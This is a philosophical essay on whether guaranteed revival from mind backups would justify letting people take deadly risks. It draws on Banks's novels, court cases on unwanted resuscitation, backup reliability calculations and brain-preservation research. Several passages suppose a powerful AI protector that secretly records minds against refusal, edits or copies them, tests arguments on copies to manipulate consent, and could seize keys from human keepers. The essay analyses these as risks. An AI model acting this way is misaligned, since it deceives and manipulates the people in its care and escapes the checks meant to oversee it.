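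Norman contrasts him with Ngaroe QiRia, the oldest person in the Culture, who has devoted his life to music and still finds it absorbing. QiRia doesn't seem to need danger to care about what he does.

Other people would also continue to suffer losses, some of them caused by the deaths of disposables. In *Look to Windward*, the soldier Quilan loses his wife in a civil war. She dies too suddenly for anyone to record her mind, and his grief makes him want to die too. By refusing a backup, a disposable exposes the people who love her to the same kind of grief, whether or not they want to take that risk.

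So guaranteed revival would make some kinds of courage rarer and leave others much as they are. The parachutist could still show the courage to jump despite pain and fear, but someone who prizes the courage to risk permanent death, which she could no longer show, may not accept this as a substitute.

### Games in which a character's death is final

Video games offer a small-scale version of the choice between reversible and permanent death. Most let a player return to a save point when her character dies, but some also offer a "hardcore" mode in which death is permanent. In *Diablo II* (2000), a player whose hardcore character dies may lose hundreds of hours of progress. Players could originally choose this mode only after finishing the game with an ordinary character, so those who chose it had already tried the safer version.

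Hardcore players' choice to give up second chances is evidence that some people want their mistakes to have lasting consequences. These players fight the same monsters with the same weapons as anyone else, and get nothing in return for the added risk except the way it feels to play and the respect of people who know how hard it is.

But the player doesn't die. She risks losing enough to make her careful, but she can start again the next day, which suggests that stakes can matter a great deal even when no one's life is at risk. *Diablo II* doesn't show that people would refuse a backup for their own minds, and many hardcore players would probably be horrified at the idea of refusing one.

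The parachutist might be able to arrange such intermediate stakes. She could rely on a six-month-old backup instead of making a new one on the morning of the jump, or agree that the protector would wait a year before restoring her. Either arrangement would give her a strong reason to pack her parachute properly. It would also make her death more harmful, so a protector might limit how much she could risk.

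This would satisfy someone who wants her decisions to count, but not someone who specifically wants to face the end of her life. The protector can offer that person only a real risk of permanent death.

### Whether a simulation would do as well

Suppose the parachutist says that permanent death adds nothing to the jump and that she is glad to have a backup. The protector could suggest a perfect simulation, with the same wind, view and lurch when the parachute opens, which would spare her even a temporary death. If she insists on a real plane, the protector may wonder what the real jump gives her that the simulation doesn't, since neither carries a risk of permanent death.

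She has a good answer, which is that she wants to have jumped out of a plane, and a simulation would only make her feel as if she had. People care about this difference even when no danger is involved. Someone who dreams of visiting Kyoto would usually be sorry to learn that she had spent the week in a convincing studio replica. In Banks's notes on the Culture, physical tourism fell drastically once virtual reality was perfected, then recovered until up to a tenth of the population might be travelling in space at any one time, although they could all have seen the same things at home. This is a novelist's guess, but it seems sensible.

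Howe gives a further reason that applies especially to wild places. People build playing fields to fit a sport, whereas climbers and paddlers have to adapt to the mountain or river they find. Howe thinks that dealing with an indifferent world can teach us how little we matter to it. A simulated mountain is like a playing field, because a programmer decided where to put the ice, but a real one is indifferent to a climber whether or not she has a backup.

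Many risk-takers therefore don't have to choose between permanent stakes and a simulation, because they can want a real jump without wanting death to be permanent. The argument works better against people who only want a thrill. Howe says an artificial park in a city might suit them as well as a mountain, and a good simulation might too.

A simulation could even supply the fear that a backup takes away. Banks mentions games so absorbing that a player can forget the real world exists. The parachutist could ask for a simulated jump in which she didn't know she was safe, and she would feel everything a disposable feels. She would have consented beforehand, and the protector could end the simulation if she panicked. But she would know afterwards that she had never been in danger, so a simulation would suit someone who wants the feeling more than someone who wants to have made a dangerous jump.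 It would also have to be her own idea, because a protector that created the same ignorance by secretly backing her up would be deceiving her.

### When someone refuses a backup

Linter, a character in Banks's novella *The State of the Art*, refuses almost everything a protector could offer. He comes to Earth in the 1970s with a Culture research team and decides to stay. He has almost all of the Culture's improvements to his body removed, so that he will age and die like everyone around him. He tells his friend Diziet Sma that he knows he is taking a risk, "but that's the whole point," and that he feels alive for a change.

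On Sma's last day on Earth, several men try to rob Linter and one of them stabs him. Sma and the drones watching could easily get him to a ship and save his life. Linter raises a hand and says something she doesn't catch, and then he dies for good. Norman reads the gesture as a refusal of help.

Sma thinks Linter was wrong. She regards the belief that suffering makes a life more authentic as a myth that people on Earth tell themselves because they have no choice about suffering. When people in the Culture worry that they don't suffer enough, she says, they are inventing something to worry about. Some of them catch colds on purpose to see what it is like. Sma may be right that nobody needs to suffer to live a real life, but this doesn't show that Linter should have accepted help, because he could be mistaken about what makes life worthwhile and still have the right to decide how to live his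 own.

His death is also a poor example of a self-regarding danger, because other people killed him, and a protector could have stopped them without being paternalistic towards him. Paternalism only becomes an issue once he is bleeding on the ground and waves help away, and it isn't clear that a raised hand is enough reason to withhold it.

The parachutist's refusal would be easier to interpret. Suppose she tells the protector she wants neither a backup nor rescue. If she jumps often enough, she may well be killed, so the protector faces the same conflict between her safety and her liberty as it did before backups existed.

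The conflict would at least involve fewer people. If a million jumps a year each carried her one-in-a-thousand risk, and jumpers without a backup made one in fifty of them (all these figures are invented), permanent deaths would fall from about 1,000 a year to about 20. That drop would do little to keep a protector from stopping the twenty thousand jumps made without a backup. A protector that was prepared to ground every plane to save a thousand people might not do so to save twenty, but it could ask who had a backup and stop only the jumpers who didn't.

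The protector might try the milder rule that anybody can jump who first makes a backup. For most people this would be as minor a restriction as Dworkin's seat-belt law, but for the disposable parachutist it would be more like a ban on mountain-climbing, because it would remove the risk of lasting loss that she came for. The protector can fairly ask how a recording in a distant vault could spoil a jump that is otherwise the same. Climbers who refuse bolts choose a climb that demands more of them, but a backup doesn't change what the parachutist has to do in the air. Refusing one therefore looks more like refusing a helmet, which few people admire in a climber.

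The disposable could reply that jumping without a backup changes what her decision means. She is deciding that the jump is worth risking her life, whereas with a backup she would be risking only a morning. Howe thinks that risk forces people to work out what really matters to them, and a person might value having to make that decision honestly. The reply shows that she wants something intelligible that a backup would take from her, even if it doesn't show that she is wise, so the protector can't dismiss her as confused.

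Even a soft paternalist would want to be sure that she isn't trying to die. Quilan agrees to a suicide mission because he can't bear to live without his wife. If a man in his state took up parachuting without a backup, he might look like any other disposable. The protector could talk to her, insist on a delay and offer her a backup again before each flight. After a year of this, the protector might be certain that she knows the odds, enjoys her life and means what she says. Mill would then let her jump. The hard paternalist would still want to stop her, and would have more reason to than before, because she could now jump without risking the loss of everything.

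## The objection from control over backups and consent to revival

A parachutist might also refuse a backup because she doesn't trust whoever would keep it. A protector already decides which dangers people may face. If it keeps their backups, it also decides whom to revive, when, and with which memories. Even cautious people depend on it, since they can still die of a stroke or in a road accident.

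The objection is that a keeper's power over backups and revival takes away more liberty than the permission to jump gives back. If so, the case for letting her jump fails at premise 2, which holds only if someone can guarantee revival without that loss of liberty. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that a slave is unfree even if his master is kind, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. On that view, everyone loses liberty as soon as a keeper has unchecked power over their revival, however well the keeper behaves. Someone who counts only actual interference would first want to know what the keeper could do and whether anyone would find out.

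### What a keeper could do

A keeper could punish the parachutist by leaving her record in storage after she dies. This would amount to a death penalty without a trial, and the keeper could truthfully say that the fall killed her. The keeper could also revive her on conditions, such as a promise to stop criticising it, or delay her revival for fifty years, until her complaint no longer mattered. The threat would weigh most on the people who used their new freedom most. A woman who makes a hundred dangerous jumps a year has more reason to stay on good terms with the keeper than someone who rarely risks her life.

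A protector that keeps a backup from every year of a person's life can also choose which one to revive. If she turned against it at thirty-eight, it could bring her back as she was at thirty-seven. Everything in that backup would be genuine, and she would sincerely deny that anyone had tampered with her mind. A kinder protector might do the same to spare her the memory of a bad year.

Editing the stored mind would give its keeper even more control. Nobody knows how to change a stored mind so that its owner becomes more trusting, but a keeper that understood minds well enough to rebuild them might learn how. The revived owner couldn't discover the change by examining her own thoughts, because she would be examining them with the edited mind.

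The keeper could run copies as well. It could put them to work, like Hanson's ems, or question one of them about things the parachutist would never tell it. It could even use them to get her consent. If the protector wanted her to give up jumping, it could try ten thousand arguments on ten thousand copies, delete the copies, and bring her the argument that worked best. She would have one friendly conversation and change her mind. Mill allowed other people to reason with her, but he wasn't thinking of anyone who could first test their arguments on copies of her.

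These concerns still apply if Olson is right that a copy is somebody else, because the keeper is then mistreating another person, who never agreed to anything.

### Revival and hell in *Surface Detail*

Banks's *Surface Detail* (2010) depicts both a generous and a monstrous use of this technology. Lededje Y'breq has belonged since birth to Joiler Veppers, the richest man in her society, because of her father's debt. He rapes her repeatedly and murders her when she tries to escape. She wakes in a new body aboard a Culture ship. Years earlier, a visiting ship had given her a neural lace, a device in the brain that recorded her mind and sent it to the nearest Culture ship as she died. The critic Abigail Nussbaum, writing in Strange Horizons, calls her "unwitting", and according to Gizmodo's *In Iain M. Banks’ Surface Detail, a real war over virtual Hells*, the ship implanted the lace on a whim.

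Nobody asked Lededje whether she wanted a backup, so she had no chance to refuse one. There was some excuse for doing it secretly, because Veppers would presumably have removed the lace if he had known about it, and most people in her position would want to come back. But her body also carries an elaborate tattoo, written into every cell, that marks her as property. The ship treated her far better than Veppers did, but it too altered her body without asking. When she later sets out to kill Veppers, the Culture sends an agent to intercept her before she causes a diplomatic incident.

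The other case concerns the virtual war in which Vatueil keeps dying. Its outcome will decide whether societies may keep running hells, which are simulated worlds where they torture the recorded minds of people they think deserve it. Gizmodo points out that the technology behind Lededje's revival also makes the hells possible. Two academics, Prin and Chay, enter their own society's hell to gather evidence that it exists, which their politicians deny. Prin gets out but has to leave Chay behind. Politicians who support the hell then use her as a hostage, trying to win him over by promising to release her.

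TV Tropes' *Surface Detail*, a plot summary written by fans, says that Chay is restored from a backup and is alive outside hell, while the copy in hell becomes a separate person and lives through a whole lifetime in a few weeks. Chay's friends could see that she was safe while knowing nothing about what was happening to the copy.

One politician argues that people need the threat of punishment after death to stop them from behaving like beasts. Nussbaum complains that Banks makes this too easy to dismiss, because he never explains who goes to the hells or for what crimes. It would be harder to condemn a keeper that confined a murderer such as Veppers for a fixed term, after a trial and without torture, much as states already do with living prisoners. But a keeper could hold a recorded mind indefinitely, on a computer that only the keeper can inspect, whereas death ends a living prisoner's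 sentence and outsiders can visit a prison. In the novel, Veppers supplies the hardware for about 70 per cent of the hells.

### Whether to keep a secret backup of someone who refused

Unlike Lededje, the disposable parachutist has refused to be backed up. Suppose she has said this clearly for years, and the protector could record her mind during a routine brain scan without her ever finding out.

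The best argument for making the record is that she loses nothing if the protector has the option. A record in a vault doesn't hurt her or change what she does in the air. If she changes her mind as she falls and radios for help, the protector can do what she asks only if the record exists. If she never changes her mind, it can delete the record after the funeral, but it can't make one once the fall has destroyed her brain. Mill's bystander could rely on a similar difference between reversible and irreversible choices when he seized the man on the bridge.

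This assumes that the protector would use the record only at her request. A protector willing to ignore her refusal of the recording might well ignore her refusal of revival too. It also could not settle doubts about her wishes by asking her after the fall, because waking the copy to ask would already revive her.

The disposable can object that the secret backup removes the stakes she chose. She believes that a mistake will end her life, and she has said her goodbyes accordingly. If the protector would revive her whatever she said, she has spent years making the safe jump she turned down. If it would wait for her call, the stakes are nearly what she thinks they are, but the protector has still overridden her decision about what may be done with her mind. The record also exposes her to theft, editing and unauthorised copying, and it makes it possible for someone to put her in a hell, which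 nobody could do if no record of her existed. If people learned that the protector kept secret backups, no disposable could again believe that her refusal had worked.

The case against the secret backup seems stronger, mainly because the protector can openly offer her a sealed record that only her own call for help would unlock. Accepting it would give her everything the secret backup was supposed to give her, and if she declines, she has turned down the option that the protector claimed to be preserving for her.

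### What courts have treated as the injury

Hospitals already revive people who have asked them not to. A do-not-resuscitate order is an instruction not to try to restart a patient's heart or breathing. Patients and their families sometimes sue when staff ignore such an order or give other life-saving treatment the patient refused, and courts then have to decide how saving someone's life can injure her.

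The Ontario Court of Appeal's *Malette v. Shulman* (1990) concerned a blood transfusion. Georgette Malette arrived at a hospital unconscious and bleeding heavily after a car crash. A nurse found a signed card in her purse saying that she was a Jehovah's Witness and wanted no blood under any circumstances. Dr David Shulman gave her transfusions anyway because he doubted that the card expressed her current wishes, and he refused to stop when her daughter arrived and objected. Malette recovered well and sued him.

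The trial judge found that Shulman had treated Malette competently and might well have saved her life. He still awarded her C$20,000 for battery, which includes touching someone without consent in a way that offends a reasonable sense of dignity. The appeal court upheld the award, holding that the injury was the violation of her right to control her own body and accepting that she had suffered mentally and emotionally because of it. Doctors may normally treat an unconscious patient in an emergency because they can assume a reasonable person would want help, but the court held that they can't assume this about someone who has refused in advance. By that reasoning, the disposable parachutist is like Malette, who had refused in advance, while Lededje is like an unconscious patient without a card.

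The court explained that Jehovah's Witnesses believe accepting blood forfeits their chance of resurrection and eternal salvation. So for Malette, the transfusion threatened a permanent loss, and a protector can't assume that everyone agrees about which outcome is irreversible.

The court also said that a state may forbid activities inherently dangerous to life, although it may not generally force a competent adult to accept life-saving treatment. A protector that followed both rules might ground the parachutist's plane, but if she jumped anyway, it would have to respect her refusal of rescue. According to the case for guaranteed revival, the protector should do nearly the opposite and let her jump, then bring her back. The court added, however, that it wasn't considering a healthy patient who wanted to die.

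In *Anderson v. St. Francis-St. George Hospital, Inc* (1996), the Ohio Supreme Court awarded nothing to the estate of a patient who was resuscitated against his wishes. Edward Winter, who was 82, entered hospital with chest pains and fainting, and told his doctor he didn't want to be resuscitated. His wife had deteriorated after a similar procedure, according to the Associated Press' *Man’s Family Loses ‘Wrongful Life’ Suit*, and he feared the same would happen to him. The doctor put an order not to resuscitate him on his chart. Three days after Winter arrived, his heart went into a dangerous rhythm and a nurse shocked it back to normal. Two days later he had a stroke that left him partly paralysed, and he died two years after that. His estate had sought $100,000 in medical expenses.

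The court accepted that Winter had a right to refuse, but ruled for the hospital by four votes to three. The majority would not treat continued life as an injury, partly because no jury can put a price on it. The estate could recover only for harm done by the shock itself, such as burns or broken bones, and there was none. The majority thought the shock had contributed to the stroke only by prolonging his life. The dissenting judges wanted to let the estate try to prove otherwise. Pollack, Steinmetz and Lens (1997) wrote in *Anderson v. St. Francis-St. George Hospital* that the court had recognised a right but failed to provide a remedy.

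According to CaseBriefsCo's summary of *Anderson v. St. Francis-St. George Hosp., Inc.*, Winter thanked the nurse once he was lucid, but he also sued before he died. His thanks might encourage a protector that wants to keep a secret backup, since people do sometimes welcome a rescue they had refused, but he may only have been polite.

Other American cases have focused on suffering. In *Greenberg v Montefiore New Rochelle Hosp* (2022), New York's Appellate Division reinstated a suit over a man with advanced Alzheimer's disease. His widow alleged that a doctor had ordered antibiotics against his written instructions, and that he then spent about a month in pain before dying. The court treated the pain as the injury and saw no need to decide whether he would have been better off dead, because he had already said what he wanted. Plank (2019) reported in *Jury awards $400K to estate of Helena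 man resuscitated against his will* that a Montana jury awarded the estate of Rodney Knoepfle $209,100 for medical care and $200,000 for suffering after a hospital revived him against his wishes.

These remedies would apply to an unwanted rescue, but most of them are poorly suited to restoration. Battery requires touching, and a keeper that builds a new body from a record never touches the old one. A painless restoration leaves no pain to compensate, and perhaps no bills. If a woman who had refused revival woke up healthy in the clinic, her only complaint would be that someone else had decided what would become of her. The Ontario court took that complaint most seriously, but money would do little to address it. She could ask to die again, but the keeper would still have left her to choose between suicide and a life she had refused.

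### Safeguards and what they cost

Defenders of guaranteed revival could reply that keepers need not have unchecked power, for instance if control is divided among several of them. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir described a way to split a key so that, for example, any three of five holders can unlock a file together but two cannot. To use invented figures, suppose each keeper has a 5 per cent chance of losing its share and a separate 5 per cent chance of being willing to abuse the record.

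| Keepers needed to unlock the record | Chance that too few shares survive | Chance that enough keepers would abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | About 1 in 3 million | 22.6% |
| Any three of five | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| All five | 22.6% | About 1 in 3 million |

Requiring three of the five is much safer on both counts than relying on a single keeper, for whom both chances would be 5 per cent. Requiring more than three protects people better against abuse but makes revival less reliable. The calculation assumes that the keepers fail independently, so it is too optimistic if a single cause could make several fail together, such as a flaw shared by five AIs of the same design.

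The parachutist could also hold a key that the keepers could do nothing without. She would be dead when they needed it, so she would have to leave it with a friend, who might lose it, sell it or refuse to hand it over. Even a 1 per cent chance of losing this key would raise the chance of a failed revival, in the arrangement with three of five keepers, from 0.12 per cent to about 1.1 per cent.

She could guard against editing by giving her family a digital fingerprint of the record, a short code that would almost certainly stop matching if anyone altered the file. This hardly affects reliability. But a matching code can't prove that the clinic built the mind the file describes.

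An advance directive could state whether she wants revival, from which record, and after how long. Hospital cases suggest that staff would sometimes forget the directive or not know about it. Knoepfle wore a wristband saying that he didn't want resuscitation, but the staff forgot and revived him. According to the Flathead Beacon, they revived him again the next day after confirming the order. In the New York Appellate Division's *Cianci v University of Rochester* (2025), emergency staff gave a man chest compressions because they didn't know he had signed a form refusing them. The court accepted that such a mistake can be grounds for a malpractice claim, but set aside the jury's award because no expert had established what the hospital was required to do. Courts may also read a directive narrowly. Legal Newsline's *Hospital defeats battery accusations after keeping woman alive* reports that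 an Indiana court decided the do-not-resuscitate terms in a 91-year-old woman's living will did not apply to her hospital stay.

A directive can also cause the opposite mistake, if a keeper wrongly concludes that someone wanted to stay dead. The keeper has more time than Shulman, who had to act within minutes. As long as nobody has deleted the record, the keeper can talk to the person's family and check her papers before deciding, although the person misses more of her life the longer this takes.

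Finally, the law could forbid anyone to run a copy except to restore a dead person who had consented to revival. That would prohibit forced labour, interrogation and the hells, but also the most convincing test of a backup, which is to run it and see whether a working mind results. The keepers could still check that the file was intact, but they might not learn that the original scan was faulty until the parachutist was dead. The ban would also be hard to enforce, because whoever made the scan could have kept an extra copy, and a computer running a mind might look much like any other from outside.

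All these rules need someone strong enough to enforce them against the protector. An AI that can prevent almost any accident could probably take the keys from five human keepers, or scan people without telling them. Its makers could limit its power, but then it would reach fewer people in time and be less able to defend the vaults. If they don't limit it, people have to rely on its goodwill, as Pettit's slave relies on his master's.

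## How certain revival and survival would have to be

Even a well-meaning protector can lose a backup. The case for permitting any danger depends on revival never failing. No real arrangement could guarantee that, so the practical question is how close to certain revival has to be. A parachutist who relies on a backup needs the protector to be able to make a living person from it, and she needs that person to be her. Better engineering can make the first more likely, but it can do very little about the second.

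### Losing every copy at once

Let q be the chance that something destroys one copy of her backup in a given year. If she has n copies, and losing one doesn't make losing another more likely, the chance of losing all of them in the same year is qⁿ. If q were 1 per cent (an invented figure), that chance would be 1 in 10,000 with two copies, 1 in a million with three and 1 in ten billion with five.

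The protector has to replace lost copies to keep the odds this good for centuries. Suppose it checks the vaults every December and copies a surviving record into any that have failed. The backup then disappears only if all the copies fail in a single year. The table shows how likely that is over a thousand years. The last column adds a common-cause failure, one event that destroys several safeguards at once, with an invented chance of 1 in 100,000 a year.

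| Copies | Chance of losing all in 1,000 years, if copies fail independently | The same, with a shared disaster possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.996% | 99.996% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 10.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 1 in 10 million | 1.0% |

If a single disaster could destroy every copy, a third copy helps a great deal, but a fourth and fifth add almost nothing. If k is the yearly chance of such a disaster, the yearly chance of losing everything with n copies is k + (1 − k)qⁿ, which can't fall below k however many copies there are. A protector with three good copies should therefore focus on reducing k.

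This mostly means making the copies less alike. Distance alone isn't enough, as APTrust's *Copy backup version replica what are we actually counting* (2026) explains for digital archives. A cloud company may store a file in several regions, but every copy still depends on that one company. The engineer David Rosenthal, in *Keeping Bits Safe*, also recommends more copies and more independent ones, but he thinks it is hard to know how many are enough. The likelihood of a rare disaster is hard to estimate because an archive may run for decades without one.

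Several dangers could affect every copy of the parachutist's mind. A war might destroy all the vaults, or malicious software might spread through the network that connects them. A faulty scanner would put the same error into all five copies, which could make them all useless. If only the protector knows how to restore people, the records would survive its breakdown, but nobody could use them to revive the parachutist.

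While she is alive, though, she can replace her backup. If the protector notices that every copy is gone, it can ask her not to jump until it has scanned her again. She is in danger only if she dies before anyone notices. A hidden fault, such as one in the scanner, is therefore worse for her than a fire that everyone can see.

Her jump also can't damage the vaults, so her death and the loss of her backups would be independent events. The same is true of most dangers that threaten only the person who chooses them. An experiment that might destroy every vault on Earth would threaten other people too, so a protector could forbid it without paternalism.

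### How many copies a very long life would need

Any fixed number of copies will eventually fail. With two independent copies, each with a 1 per cent yearly risk of loss, the chance of having lost both reaches one half after about 7,000 years. A protector that wanted to keep people alive indefinitely would have to keep adding copies, which might seem to require an impossible amount of storage.

Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) prove in *Indefinite survival through backup copies* that the number of copies only has to grow with the logarithm of time, which is very slow. For example, suppose the protector starts with two copies and adds a third in year 10, a fourth in year 100, a fifth in year 1,000, and so on at each power of ten. After a billion years there would be eleven.

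This works because each added copy cuts the yearly risk to a hundredth of what it was, while each period is only ten times as long as the last. The first nine years add 9 in 10,000 to the chance of losing everything, the next ninety add 9 in 100,000, and each later period adds a tenth as much as the one before. The total never exceeds 1 in 1,000, however long the series runs.

The number of copies can also grow too slowly. If the protector added a copy only each time the record's age multiplied by a hundred, each new period would be a hundred times as long as the last and the yearly risk a hundredth as great. Every period would then add the same risk, so the protector would be certain to lose the record eventually. In general, if μ is the chance of losing one copy in a unit of time, Sandberg and Armstrong show that log<sub>a</sub>(t) copies at time t are enough if a is greater than 1 and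 less than 1/μ. With a 1 per cent risk, a must therefore be less than 100.

The proof assumes that the copies fail independently and that the protector can replace them much faster than it loses them. Sandberg and Armstrong relax the first assumption a little. If half the copies always survive or fail together, for instance, that half counts as only one copy, so eight copies are as safe as five independent ones. The number needed still grows logarithmically. But if some risk to the whole collection never shrinks towards zero, indefinite survival is impossible. They also mention that a large store of backups might attract terrorists, so adding copies could increase the danger.

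Sandberg and Armstrong distinguish faults inside the system, such as a monitor that doesn't notice a missing copy, from disasters outside it. Several independent monitoring systems could guard against inside faults, with further systems to replace any that break, although each layer adds complexity and possible errors of its own. Outside disasters, a risk the copies share, set the real limit. Sandberg and Armstrong expect them to dominate in practice, and see no advantage in more copies beyond a certain point. The last such disaster would be a universe in which matter can no longer store information.

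Their result is encouraging about storage, which is the easy part of guaranteed revival. It assumes that each copy is good enough to restore someone, and nobody can make such a copy today.

### Preserving a brain and reviving a person

The best recent results come from preserving dead brains. Nectome, an American company, uses aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, in which technicians pump chemicals through the blood vessels to fix the tissue, then protect it from ice and store it cold. Ámbito's *¿Es posible transferir la mente humana a una computadora para siempre?* reports that the method had preserved rabbit and pig brains in fine detail by 2015, but can't restore their activity. A preserved brain might one day serve as a backup, but this method doesn't make rescue possible.

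In 2026 a team associated with Nectome reported a version for use after a physician-assisted death. Future Timeline (2026) describes pig brains in which neurons, their membranes and the synapses between them remained intact in fine detail, and notes that other scientists had not yet reviewed the work. The team had to start pumping within about 14 minutes of death. Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026) reports that cells had clearly broken down when pumping started closer to 18 minutes after death. Nectome planned to invite terminally ill volunteers to Oregon and begin the procedure as soon as doctors confirmed death.

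A parachutist would die in nearly the opposite conditions from a volunteer, who dies in bed on a chosen day with a surgical team waiting. She would die without warning, perhaps on a hillside, with a damaged brain. She also couldn't use the method before her jump, because it fixes brain tissue permanently. To make a backup and then walk away, she would need a scanner that reads a living brain in far more detail than any in use.

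An older method gives a better idea of what happens when someone dies in poor conditions for preservation. The forum post *Honey, I shrunk the brain* discusses samples from a man whose brain was starved of oxygen for two days before his legal death and then did not receive the antifreeze solution for another three hours. After four years in liquid nitrogen, the tissue was severely shrunken but showed no obvious ice damage, and researchers could still identify synapses under an electron microscope. It is unclear whether a future technician could tell how the tissue looked before it shrank.

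To revive someone from a preserved brain, technicians would have to scan it, work out how its parts behaved when it was alive, and build something that behaves the same way. Researchers have started on the scanning. The complete map of a fly's brain, published in 2024, has 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million connections, according to Ámbito. A 2025 map of a small piece of mouse brain has over 200,000 cells and 500 million synapses. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, about 600,000 times as many as a fly's.

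A map of a brain's wiring doesn't show what the brain was thinking, or even how strongly each cell responds to its neighbours. A computer model based on the fly's wiring has partly reproduced its feeding behaviour, but that behaviour is instinctive, so it isn't evidence that a model can recover what a particular fly had learned. Claims to have gone further deserve caution. A commenter on the post *Less Dead* suspected that the makers of an announced "fly upload" had trained it to behave like a fly, but admitted to not knowing the subject well enough to be sure. By October 2026 nobody had revived a preserved human brain or built a working copy of one. *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026), an overview of the field, considers what the research might be good for if "cognitive immortality doesn't pan out".

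### What neuroscientists and doctors expect

Whether a preserved brain could ever be enough for revival depends on how brains store memories. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists on this question. They contacted two groups between August and October 2024, offering gift cards of $75 or $20. Of those who replied, 33 had published on engrams, the physical traces of memories, and 279 had submitted work to a computational neuroscience conference.

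About 70 per cent of respondents agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and in their strengths, rather than in finer molecular details. This supports the hope of copying a mind from a map of those connections. But the median respondent gave only a 41 per cent chance that a brain successfully preserved with a method like Nectome's would keep enough information for someone to decode at least some memories. The median was 40 per cent for the chance that someone could in theory build an emulation that reproduced the original animal's long-term memories, and 62 per cent if scientists had also recorded the living brain's activity beforehand. Regular recordings during life might therefore make a better backup than a scan after death.

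Answers to the decoding question clustered around 10 per cent and 75 per cent, with fewer in between, so the median was not a typical answer. Most of these neuroscientists seem to have thought either that preservation would probably work or that it almost certainly wouldn't. The median was 30 per cent among engram researchers and 50 per cent among the others, though the difference could be due to chance.

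The figures call for caution because only 12 per cent of the engram researchers and 7 per cent of the conference group replied, and two of the three authors work for organisations with an interest in brain preservation. However, the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which should have limited the number of enthusiasts who signed up. The questions assumed technically perfect preservation. The median respondent gave even odds that someone would emulate a worm by 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125.

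A follow-up survey of 334 American doctors in October 2025 found them less hopeful. According to epocrates, 150 worked in primary care and 184 were specialists. Formosa Deportiva's *Afterlife* gives 25.5 per cent as their median estimate of the chance that a brain preserved under the right conditions could keep enough information for future revival. Few of these doctors are likely to have studied how memory works, so their answers are better evidence of what doctors will tell patients than of whether revival is possible.

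In *How likely is brain preservation to work*, McKenzie points out that the probabilities behind revival depend heavily on one another, because they all depend on whether the brain's structure holds memory. If it does, people will probably learn to read memories from it eventually. If it doesn't, every brain preserved in this way has lost what mattered, a common-cause failure that storing each one in five vaults would not prevent.

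### How philosophers answer

Even if the engineers succeed and the woman in the clinic has all the parachutist's memories and skills, philosophers disagree about whether she is the parachutist. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* report professional philosophers' 2020 answers to two similar questions, one about a teletransporter that destroys a body and builds a duplicate from new matter, and the other about replacing a brain with a digital emulation.

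| Question | Survival | Death | Other | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter | 35% | 40% | 26% | 1,575 |
| Mind uploading | 27% | 54% | 19% | 1,016 |

A backup that the protector restores in a biological body is more like the teletransporter case, while one that it runs on a computer is more like uploading. The gap between the survey results for the two cases may partly reflect doubts about whether a computer could be conscious at all. In the same survey, two-thirds of respondents said that the system in John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, which manipulates symbols by rules, doesn't understand anything.

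Among those who chose survival or death, 47 per cent thought people survive the teletransporter and 34 per cent thought they survive uploading. These shares aren't probabilities of survival, since a vote doesn't measure how good the arguments are. But a parachutist who is 99 per cent sure she would survive is claiming to have settled a question on which people who study it for a living still disagree.

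The more recent *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* measured whether members of the public morally approve of uploading, and found more approval among those who didn't believe in an afterlife than among those who were certain of one. Someone can approve of uploading as a way to leave a useful copy behind without expecting to survive it, so a protector can't learn from the study how many of the people in its care think restoration would save them.

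### The expected loss from one jump

The two kinds of doubt can go into a single calculation. Let p be the chance that a jump kills the parachutist. The letter r, which earlier stood for the chance that revival fails, will now stand for the chance that restoration works. Let c be her credence that restoration is survival, meaning how confident she is on a scale from 0 to 1. If she dies, and restoration both works and is survival, she loses m, which covers the lost interval and anything else bad about a death undone. If either condition fails, she loses V, the rest of her life. Treating the two conditions as independent, her expected loss is

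p × [c·r·m + (1 − c·r)·V].

This example uses invented numbers. A jump kills one person in a thousand, restoration works 9,999 times in 10,000, and m is a tenth of a year. V is 1,000 years, because a protector that can rebuild bodies might also let people live a very long time.

| Situation | Expected loss from one jump |
|---|---|
| No backup | 1 year |
| Backup, c = 1 | about 0.0002 year (under two hours) |
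| Backup, c = 0.99 | about 0.01 year (under four days) |
| Backup, c = 0.9 | about 0.1 year (five weeks) |
| Backup, c = 0.5 | about 0.5 year (six months) |

A backup reduces the expected loss from the jump by a factor of about 5,000 for someone with no doubts about survival, but only by half for someone who thinks survival is as likely as not. Making restoration completely reliable would save the doubter less than half an hour per jump. Like the shared disaster in the vaults, her doubt sets a minimum loss that better technology can't reduce.

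The expected loss also grows with V. A jump today takes an expected two weeks of life from a woman who has forty years left and no backup. The doubter, who has a backup and a thousand years ahead of her, loses more than twelve times as much. To bring her expected loss down to two weeks, c × r would have to be about 0.96, which means she would have to be about 96 per cent sure of coming back.

In this calculation, a year nine centuries away is worth as much as next year, so someone who cares less about the distant future would need less certainty. The calculation also treats a small chance of losing everything as equal to a sure loss of the same average size. Neither cautious people nor mountain climbers usually think that way about their lives.

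With present knowledge, r is far below 0.9999. Even if she had no doubt about survival and took the neuroscientists' 40 per cent as the chance that restoration would work, she would expect to lose about seven months per jump. Using 40 per cent is generous, because the survey covered only what would be possible in theory.

Better rescue would help the doubter much more than better vaults. If the protector could repair the doubter's own brain after nine deaths in ten, and she fully trusted that kind of revival, her expected loss would fall from six months to less than three weeks. A protector that takes the philosophical disagreement seriously should therefore put more effort into reaching people quickly than into making more copies of them.

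The average also leaves out how the losses would be distributed. Suppose a million people die and rely on their backups. If restoration fails once in 10,000 attempts, about a hundred of them are gone for good, and everyone knows who they are. If restoration isn't survival, all million are gone, and nobody notices, because a million contented people have taken their places. Someone deciding about a single jump may reasonably ignore this difference, but a protector responsible for everybody can't, because it would be making the same bet with every life at once.

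### Agar's wager against uploading

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks doubts of this kind are enough to make uploading irrational. *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (Agar, 2011) responds to Kurzweil's prediction that people will convert their biological minds into much faster electronic ones. Agar worries about consciousness rather than branching. Searle argued that computers only manipulate symbols and never think. If Searle is right, an upload has no experiences, and anyone who destroys her brain to become one kills herself.

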